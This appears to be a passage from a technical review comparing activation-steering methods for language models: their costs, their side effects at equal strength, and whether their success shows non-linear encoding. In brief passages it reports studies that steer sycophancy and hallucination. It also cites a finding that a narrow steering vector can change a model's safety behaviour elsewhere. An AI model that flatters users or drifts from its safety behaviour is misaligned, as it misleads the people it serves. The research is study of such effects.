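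The same distinction appears outside language models in *Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering* (2026), which edits systems that learn to imitate expert behavior. It shrinks the activation along some coordinates instead of adding a constant. The directions of this edit are the same for every activation if the coordinates are affine, but can vary with the activation if they are non-linear.

One can also follow a learned curve without an invertible map. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image generators, trains an encoder to estimate an activation's position z along a curve g. It then adds the difference between two points on the curve:

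h′ = h + g(z + α) − g(z)

For the curve y = x² and α = 1, the difference is again (1, 2z + 1). If the curve is straight, the difference is the same at every z, and the method reduces to linear steering. A learned edit might beat difference-in-means just by having a better direction, so each approach should also be compared with its own straight or affine version, trained on the same examples.

### Data, speed and interpretability

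The methods that need the least data and training time suit someone who needs a few behaviors. CLAS needs ten written answers per task and up to 200 prompts with yes-or-no labels, which are much quicker to produce than written answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, training CLAS took 168 seconds on average, while finding a fixed strength by generating and judging texts took about an hour. However, CLAS does not clearly improve on prompting. On the ten tasks other than harmful requests, Qwen succeeded 86.8% of the time when the prompt stated the task, and 86.3% of the time with CLAS and no such prompt.

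Methods that work from descriptions take more compute to train but need no new examples for a new concept. HyperSteer's network has 2.6 billion parameters for the 2B model and 9.2 billion for the 9B model, about as many as the model it steers. It makes prompt processing take more than three times as long, but after that it only adds a vector. FLAS is much smaller, with 98 million trained parameters for the smaller model and 255 million for the larger one, but it has to run at every token. This slows text generation by 52% and 39%, respectively. Both methods need a separate network for each model they steer.

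Flexible edits are also harder to interpret. A fixed direction from labelled examples can also be used to detect its concept. In Qwen, the directions that CLAS used detected their concepts with 96% accuracy on average across layers, compared with 69% for directions learned by ReFT and 66% for random ones. Hsu and colleagues therefore describe CLAS as interpretable. This is true of the direction d, but c, which determines when and how strongly d is applied, has no label. Since CLAS often worked with random directions too, knowing what d detects may explain little of the whole edit's effect.

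FLAS has no fixed direction to inspect. Researchers can record the shift at each token, but it depends on the description, the earlier text and the position along the path. This makes FLAS a poor tool for testing whether a model uses a particular concept. Training rewards any edit that produces the right text, including one that inserts information the model would never have represented in that form.

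## What does each method cost at equal effect?

In the broadest comparison so far, every activation edit that changed the text more than a prompt did also had larger side effects. At equal effect, trained edits generally have smaller side effects than difference-in-means vectors. It is still unclear whether non-linear edits have smaller side effects than well-trained linear ones, because most studies either test each method at only one strength or test only one kind of method.

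### Effect and cost on one curve

Suppose method A produces the target behavior in 80% of responses and lowers the model's accuracy on other questions by 10 points, while method B produces it in 50% of responses and lowers accuracy by 2 points. These results don't show which method is better, because A may have been run at a higher strength. If A were weakened until it also produced the behavior in 50% of responses, it might lower accuracy by 1 point, making it better than B, or by 4 points, making it worse.

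To find out, one can run each method at many strengths and plot the accuracy lost against the behavior gained. This gives a trade-off curve for each method. Two invented curves that pass through the points above could look like this:

| Responses with the target behavior | Points of accuracy lost by A | Points of accuracy lost by B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 65% | 6 | 7 |
| 80% | 10 | 20 |

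In the table, B does better for a mild effect and A for a strong one. The table leaves out steering strength, so the comparison holds even if its units differ between the two methods.

*Steering Under Compression* measures this with a single number, the accuracy a model loses at the strength where the effect reaches a set fraction of its maximum, such as half. This suits the study, which compares a model with compressed versions of itself. It would work less well for comparing A and B if their maximum effects were 80% and 50%, because at half the maximum their accuracy losses would be measured at effects of 40% and 25%.

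One can also compare the methods' effects at a fixed minimum text quality, but the results depend heavily on the minimum chosen. In one emotion test in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, raising the minimum quality rating from 75 to 90 out of 100 cut the measured gain of difference-in-means steering by 94 percentage points and that of the paper's own method by 64. A method with weak effects lost nothing because its texts already met the stricter standard.

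### Feature steering at its default strength

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a description such as "be funny" into new values for several SAE features. Two Llama models answered 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, reasoning step by step, while Auto Steer, a prompt or both pushed them toward one of 14 styles. GPT-4o-mini rated the style and the coherence of each response on a five-point scale:

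| Model | Method | Style | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| | prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| | both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | none | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| | prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| | both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. But in the 70B model, the prompt raised the style score by only 0.02, so it may have done no harm simply because its effect was so small. Auto Steer ran only at its default strength, and a lower strength might have matched the prompt's small effect with little harm. The result is clearest for the 8B model, where combining Auto Steer with a prompt gave more of the requested style, more coherent text and higher accuracy than Auto Steer alone.

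The averages also hide large differences between styles. Answers to exam questions already sound professional without steering (4.9 out of 5), which leaves little room for an effect. When Auto Steer made the 8B model's answers more educational, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 24.7%. Some of this drop may be due to formatting, since responses without a properly marked answer counted as wrong.

### Twenty-three methods on two models

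*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving full trade-off curves for many kinds of methods. It tests 23 methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts from the same source as AxBench's and 5 to 14 strengths for each adjustable method. Eleven measures of side effects cover the relevance and fluency of the text, knowledge, language understanding, maths, instruction following, truthfulness, social bias and safety. The overall cost is the average loss on these measures, as a fraction of each one's full range.

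On both models, no activation edit at any strength had both a stronger effect and a lower overall cost than a prompt written for the concept by another language model. This result hardly depends on the weights given to the eleven measures. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights, and in at least 99.8% of them no method beat the prompt on both effect and cost. The figure was still about 90% when most of the weight fell on a few measures.

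However, this comparison is little help in judging effects stronger than the prompt can produce. A-PSR, which learns a direction and an activation-dependent strength for every layer, raised the concept rating by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, on a scale from 0 to 2. Its overall costs were 0.11 and 0.12. The tested prompt can't produce effects that large, and it has no strength setting to increase.

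The following figures for the 2B model allow some comparisons at similar effects. They come from 50 concepts, with each method at the strength that gave it the best combined score, and all three ratings run from 0 to 2:

| Method | Kind of edit | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | adaptive strength, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoReFT | affine, four layers | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
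| LoRA | changed weights, four layers | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| FLAS | flow guided by a description, one layer | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Prompt written for the concept | none | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| RePS | one trained vector, one layer | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| HyperSteer | vector that depends on the prompt, one layer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| S-PSR | adaptive strength, one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
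| Prompt from a fixed template | none | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| ReFT-r1 | one trained vector, one layer | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference-in-means | one vector, one layer | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

RePS had nearly the same effect as the prompt written for the concept, but it lowered relevance more than four times as much. LoRA and FLAS also had similar effects, but FLAS lowered relevance more than twice as much.

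Among the activation edits, acting at several layers seems to matter more than being non-linear. LoReFT, which makes an affine edit at four layers, had a stronger effect than FLAS at a lower cost. A-PSR and S-PSR use the same kind of edit, and the version that acts on all layers had a much stronger effect and a lower cost. That version also trains more parameters, so the number of layers may not be the only reason.

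Ten methods are missing from the table because they raised the combined score by less than 0.1. They include both SAE methods (neither of which clamps features), a rotation method and two methods that follow the gradient of a learned non-linear function.

The setup may have put some methods at a disadvantage. All single-layer edits act at layer 20 because the developers of HyperSteer, FLAS and S-PSR trained their methods there. In AxBench, difference-in-means did much better at layer 10 of the same 2B model than at layer 20. Yang and colleagues also trained FLAS on 500 concepts, far fewer than its developers used.

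Side effects also grew on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Difference-in-means added as much of the concept as it did on English prompts, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and its loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. FLAS lost more than half of its effect. A-PSR and LoRA each kept 92% of their improvement in the combined score, and the prompt written for the concept kept all of its improvement.

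Some side effects depend on the steering direction, so general damage to the model, such as added noise, can't explain all of them. Some weak edits slightly improved the 2B model's MMLU accuracy, and the gain disappeared or turned into a loss when Yang and colleagues reversed the direction.

### How much steering fits into a budget?

Raj fixes the cost in advance and asks how much difference-in-means steering it allows. The study covers four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviors, such as sycophancy and hallucination, each steered in both directions. This gives 56 combinations. For each one, Raj chose the layer by its effect on the behavior, then the strength with the largest effect that kept the accuracy loss within 1, 3 or 5 points. The limit applied to each of three benchmarks, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, and to the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval.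 Raj then tested the chosen settings on new questions:

| Allowed loss | Combinations with any usable strength | Still effective and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

With the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still had a clear effect on new questions, so the failures were mostly on the accuracy requirement. The true failure rate is probably lower, because the confidence interval alone can exceed 1 point with 1,200 to 1,500 questions per benchmark.

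Raj also compared the steering vector with random vectors that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The random vectors had almost no effect on the target behavior, so the disturbance doesn't explain the steering vector's effect.

Other abilities declined even when results on three benchmarks stayed within the limit. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on the maths test GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6%. With only 64 GSM8K questions, the accuracy drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations.

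The effects also changed when the models wrote full responses instead of choosing between two answers. Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but steering in either direction increased hallucination, raising its average rating from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. A trade-off curve from multiple-choice questions can therefore give the wrong effect as well as the wrong cost.

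### Inventing facts in summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) measured both sides of the trade-off in longer text. They used difference-in-means vectors to steer the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They tested 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

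Quality fell substantially at steering strengths above 2. The outputs first included made-up details that fit the steering target, such as happy events that were not in the article, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the target. Steering sentiment produced more made-up details than steering readability.

Prompting had almost no effect on quality, but it often changed the text less than steering did. On news articles, Llama 1B's average sentiment score was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt for an optimistic summary. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. In the 8B model, sentiment steering left quality almost unchanged up to a strength of 1.5. For a mild change of tone, the two methods may therefore affect quality about equally, and steering can change the tone more with a greater loss of quality. In larger models,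 prompting and steering gave similar control.

Combining steering with a matching prompt worked best at moderate strengths. In Gemma 12B, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to change the sentiment score by about 0.5, while the combination needed a strength of only 0.5. The combination can damage the text more than steering alone at the same strength, so comparing them at equal strength would miss the combination's advantage.

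Braun and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which skips tokens whose activations already show more of the target property than the average positive example. It reduced both the damage and the effect. Lowering the steering strength would also reduce both, so this result doesn't show that the condition helps. Testing this would require raising the strength of conditional steering until its effect matched that of ordinary steering, and then comparing the damage.

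### Side effects on politics, flattery and safety

Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning miss some of the most important side effects. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released in 2025 as SteeringControl, tested five methods with constant or affine edits on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used 18 datasets on topics such as hallucination, bias, flattery, morality and politics, and calculated two scores:

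effectiveness = (score after steering − score before) / (1 − score before)

entanglement = √(average squared change on the other datasets)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score, so the effectiveness is 0.5. Entanglement includes improvements as well as losses, because both are unintended.

Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points on average, but flattery and other social behaviors changed much more, as did moral and political judgments. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that a vector derived from one narrow task can also change a model's safety behavior in unrelated areas. The size of this change depends on the model and the layer.

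Siu and colleagues compare methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement, which can favor edits that do very little. For example, LAT had ratios above 7 for reducing bias in two models, although no method closed even 20% of the gap on bias. In the invented example, B's ratio of effect to cost falls from 30 at the mildest setting to 4 at the strongest, so the ratio depends on the strength of the edit as much as on the method.

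They also provide better evidence for conditional steering. By default, they excluded settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. Removing this rule made hallucination steering more effective but often more than doubled entanglement. When they instead applied the edit only to prompts similar to the target prompts, the effect was at least as large and entanglement was much lower. This near-comparison at equal effect favors the conditional, and therefore non-linear, edit. Conditional steering did poorly on bias because the bias questions resembled ordinary prompts too closely.

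### Missing comparisons

| Study | Methods | Models | Not included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprejer and colleagues | SAE features, prompting, both together | Llama, 8B and 70B | fixed vectors, other strengths |
| Yang and colleagues | fixed vectors, SAE directions, rotation, learned edits, flows, prompting, fine-tuning | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | clamping, manifold steering, other model families |
| Raj | difference-in-means | four models, 7B to 8B | prompting, all other edits |
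| Braun and colleagues | difference-in-means, with and without a condition, prompting | 13 models, 0.6B to 70B | SAE features, trained edits |
| Siu and colleagues | constant and affine edits, with and without a condition | three models, 2B to 8B, and two smaller ones | prompting, SAE features, trained edits |

None of the five studies includes Curveball steering, K-Steering or CLAS, so there are no broad measurements of what these methods cost. The only study with trained edits stops at 9 billion parameters. A comparison that could show whether a non-linear edit is worth its complexity would need:

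- Side effects at several fixed levels of effect, with a note wherever a method can't reach the level.
- Prompts of different intensity, so that prompting has a curve too, and combinations of prompting with each edit.
- Tests of many unrelated concepts and behaviors. Selectivity scores for individual concepts could be part of this, alongside general benchmarks.
- New prompts for the final test, including other formats and languages, after fixing the layer and strength.
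- Long responses. Yang and colleagues rated at most 128 tokens per text, while some of Raj's steered responses had not ended after 4,096.
- Several model sizes from the same family, with the layer and strength chosen separately for each.
- The same training examples and the same number of trial settings for every method, including the best fixed vector one can train on those examples.
- A check of the language model judge against people. In AxBench, the judge's ratings correlated with human ratings about as well as human ratings did with each other (0.58 and 0.57), but this rests on five people who each rated 30 texts. Random errors average out over many texts, whereas a judge that prefers the style of one method would distort the whole comparison.

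## Does success with a non-linear edit show that the model's encoding is non-linear?

Success with a non-linear edit does not show that the model's encoding is non-linear. A flexible enough edit can make a model behave as intended regardless of how the model encodes the concept, and this works even in networks with random weights. Success with a linear edit is also weak evidence that the encoding is linear. Better evidence comes from comparing simple and flexible edits under the same conditions and checking whether the edits still work on new tasks.

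An edit can follow the curve y = x² by moving (x, y) to (x + 1, y + 2x + 1). If later layers' measure of a concept depends only on x, this edit raises the concept by exactly 1, just as adding the fixed vector (1, 0) would, so its success does not depend on following the curve.

### Any algorithm can fit any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves the extent of this problem for causal abstraction, a way to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Distributed alignment search uses a learned rotation to find an intermediate variable of the algorithm, such as the carry in an addition, and swap it between inputs. If the output changes as it would in the algorithm, researchers usually conclude that the network uses the variable.

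The proof replaces the rotation with an arbitrary invertible map. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activation.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
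- The network solves the task.

The map can work like a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so the map itself can compute the carry in 27 + 35 and store it in a separate coordinate. Removing the carry gives a combination of coordinates that no real input produces. The inverse map can send this combination to any activation that makes the network answer 52, even if the network never computed a carry.

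The theorem shows that such a map exists but doesn't show that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In the task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name the recipient, Juana. The proposed variable is whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The maps reached 100% accuracy even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training. A linear map came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

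In practice, the maps sometimes failed. In a small network that compared pairs of vectors, one proposed algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy even with a non-linear map, probably because the map was too small. In the mango task, a map trained on one set of names did not work on sentences with other names.

Linear maps may miss a non-linear encoding, while unrestricted maps can seem to reveal one that the model doesn't have. There is no agreed rule for how flexible a map should be. The theorem concerns swaps between inputs, but the same problem arises for a steering method with millions of trained parameters, because the method itself may perform computation that the researcher attributes to the model.

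### Linear maps can also find features that aren't there

Restricting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an absurd grammar rule: a male subject takes "is" and a female subject takes "are". Pythia-1B does not follow this rule, but a linear map can make it appear to.

Suppose one coordinate of an activation, g, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and another, n, makes the verb plural when it is positive. All subjects are singular, with n = −1, so a man has the activation (−1, −1) and a woman (1, −1). An invertible linear change gives the new coordinates g and n − g, which are −1 and 0 for the man. Replacing the first with the woman's value, 1, and changing back to the original coordinates gives (1, 1), so the verb becomes plural. The swap has changed n along with g, although the model never connects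 these two directions.

A more worrying case is the carry in two-digit addition, which researchers had seriously proposed as a feature of Llama-3.1-8B. A rotation could not find it, but a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates could. Deleting those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same accuracy as after deleting random dimensions. The model therefore seems to depend on them very little, although later layers might have compensated.

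Another warning sign is that, for the carry, one direction in the two-dimensional space separated the inputs and a perpendicular direction changed the answer. For a genuine feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, each input already lies in the region that produces its own output.

### Different vectors can have the same effect

Even when a fixed vector works, other vectors may work equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove this for small edits, where

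change in the logits ≈ αJv

J is the Jacobian, a matrix of how strongly each logit responds to each entry of the activation. If another vector n satisfies Jn = 0, adding n to v does not change the output. In the example where later layers do not use y, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same effect.

The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly and that such a vector n exists. But n may not exist, since a model has many more logits than activation entries. J also varies between prompts, so n would have to satisfy the equation for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath did not measure J. Instead, they found that the activations for 200 prompts varied noticeably in at most 139 directions. But 200 activations can't vary in more than 199 directions, and later layers may also respond to directions in which these activations barely varied.

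They also steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B toward traits such as politeness, using either v alone or v plus a random perpendicular vector. Trait scores differed by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. However, the added vector had length 1, which may be short compared with v. When they added one as long as v, the logits changed 54–105% as much as they had from steering itself. The edits therefore had similar effects on the traits but could be told apart.

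Their comparison of two ways to find a vector is more convincing. Difference-in-means and principal component analysis gave vectors with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the trait scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. A simpler possible explanation is that both vectors barely affect the trait, which would also make the scores similar.

### Steered activations are not natural ones

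A successful edit can also put the model into a state it would not reach by itself. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation has zero probability of exactly matching one produced by a prompt, because the possible prompts are countable and activation space is continuous. Even a vector designed to match a prompt's activation at one token would almost surely fail to do so at the next.

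The theorem assumes smooth activation functions such as GELU, randomly initialized weights, a finite number of training steps and exact arithmetic. The proof does not cover the rounding that occurs in real models. The theorem also applies only to exact matches, so an activation that differs from a natural one in the tenth decimal place counts as unreachable. A prompt could still produce a very similar activation or the same text.

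In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used function vectors to steer a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the difference between the model's activations with correct examples and with shuffled ones. When shortened to the length of that difference, they had almost no effect. Copying the activation from the prompt with correct examples at the steered layer also did almost nothing, although copying it at all later layers worked.

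The vectors therefore did not work by recreating the model's usual activation at that layer. The study used one task and layer per model, chosen for their strong steering effect, so the ratios may not be typical.

Unnatural activations are not always a problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that difference-in-means edits, SAEs and distributed alignment search all produced them. The paper distinguishes shifts that later layers ignore from shifts that activate pathways the model does not normally use. The second kind can produce the expected output through those pathways instead of the model's usual mechanism.

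### Curved concepts can be nearly straight at close range

Non-linear encodings may matter less for controlling a model than for understanding it, because a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. On a circle of radius 1, a straight step of 0.1 along the tangent ends only 0.005 outside the circle, while a step of 1 ends 0.41 outside it. A sequence of short linear steps can therefore follow a curve that no single vector can. For example, a single step of 1.57, a quarter of the circumference, ends 1.86 from the center, while ten steps of 0.157, each along a new tangent, end 1.12 from the center.

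*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) applies a similar idea to the layers of a model, approximating each one by its Jacobian near a typical activation. The error is at most proportional to the squared distance from that activation, so moving ten times as far can make it a hundred times as large.

They also found that one Jacobian per layer can be used for many inputs. In Gemma-2-2B, they compared the directions to which each layer responds most strongly on different prompts, and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. Unrelated prompts reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but scored lower in the middle layers, where much steering takes place. Even related prompts scored only about 0.5 there.

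Their steering method, A-LQR, adds this shift at every layer:

h′ − h = (t − v·h)Kv

Here v is the difference-in-means direction, scaled to length 1, and t is the target amount of the concept. K is a matrix computed from the Jacobians to account for what later layers do to the edit. If K left v unchanged, the edit would set the amount of the concept to t. K stays fixed while the model generates text, so the edit at each layer is affine.

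On a test of truthful answers, A-LQR beat ODESteer, which moves activations by solving a differential equation. The truthfulness score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, in percent:

| Model | Truthfulness, no steering | ODESteer | A-LQR | MMLU, no steering | ODESteer | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 | 63.5 | 67.8 | 51.9 | 52.9 | 48.8 |
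| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 | 62.4 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 59.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 | 71.6 | 76.3 | 78.8 | 78.1 | 71.7 |

A-LQR's higher truthfulness came with a loss of general knowledge in two of the three models. A-LQR also reduced toxic continuations in Llama-3-8B from 5.1% to 0.1%, compared with 0.6% for the best earlier method. These results support using several affine edits for control, but they don't show that truthfulness or toxicity has a linear encoding.

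### What would count as evidence?

The most useful control is a linear edit trained and tuned in the same way. If both edits work equally well, non-linearity doesn't explain the success. If only the non-linear edit works, that may be because it is more flexible rather than because the encoding is non-linear, so further tests are necessary.

**Restricted edits** can test a specific hypothesis. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) distinguishes features that a model encodes as a position along a line, as an angle on a circle, or as a magnitude. An edit that can change only an angle has much less freedom than a general neural network, so its success is stronger evidence about the encoding. Manifold steering's reverse test also provides useful evidence, because it did not require the activations to lie on a curve.

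Testing the method on **untrained models** shows how much it can achieve by itself. If it works equally well in a network with random weights, its success is weak evidence about what the trained model learned. The same applies to SAEs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites a finding by Heap and colleagues that SAE features can get similar interpretability scores in trained and random transformers.

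**Transfer** to new inputs tests whether the edit has captured the variable or only fits its training examples. The mango map failed on new names. Dalton's carry intervention mostly failed on new addition problems, even after training on 1,024 pairs.

The best test is whether the model then uses the edited value correctly. Shih and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves. The state included a bit (0 or 1) that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit by adding a fixed vector for each state to the activation at one token, without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the flipped bit in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed accordingly, which would not happen if the edit only made one answer more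 likely.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a non-linearly encoded variable that affects the output of a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks have such variables. The weekday circle did not count as an example, because it lies in a plane that a linear projection can isolate.

An engineer who only wants to control the model may not need to know how it encodes a concept, as long as the non-linear edit works on new prompts with few side effects. The encoding matters when the goal is to remove an ability or explain an answer. For example, editing the two dimensions for the carry could change Llama's sums, but the model would still add correctly if someone deleted them to stop it from carrying.
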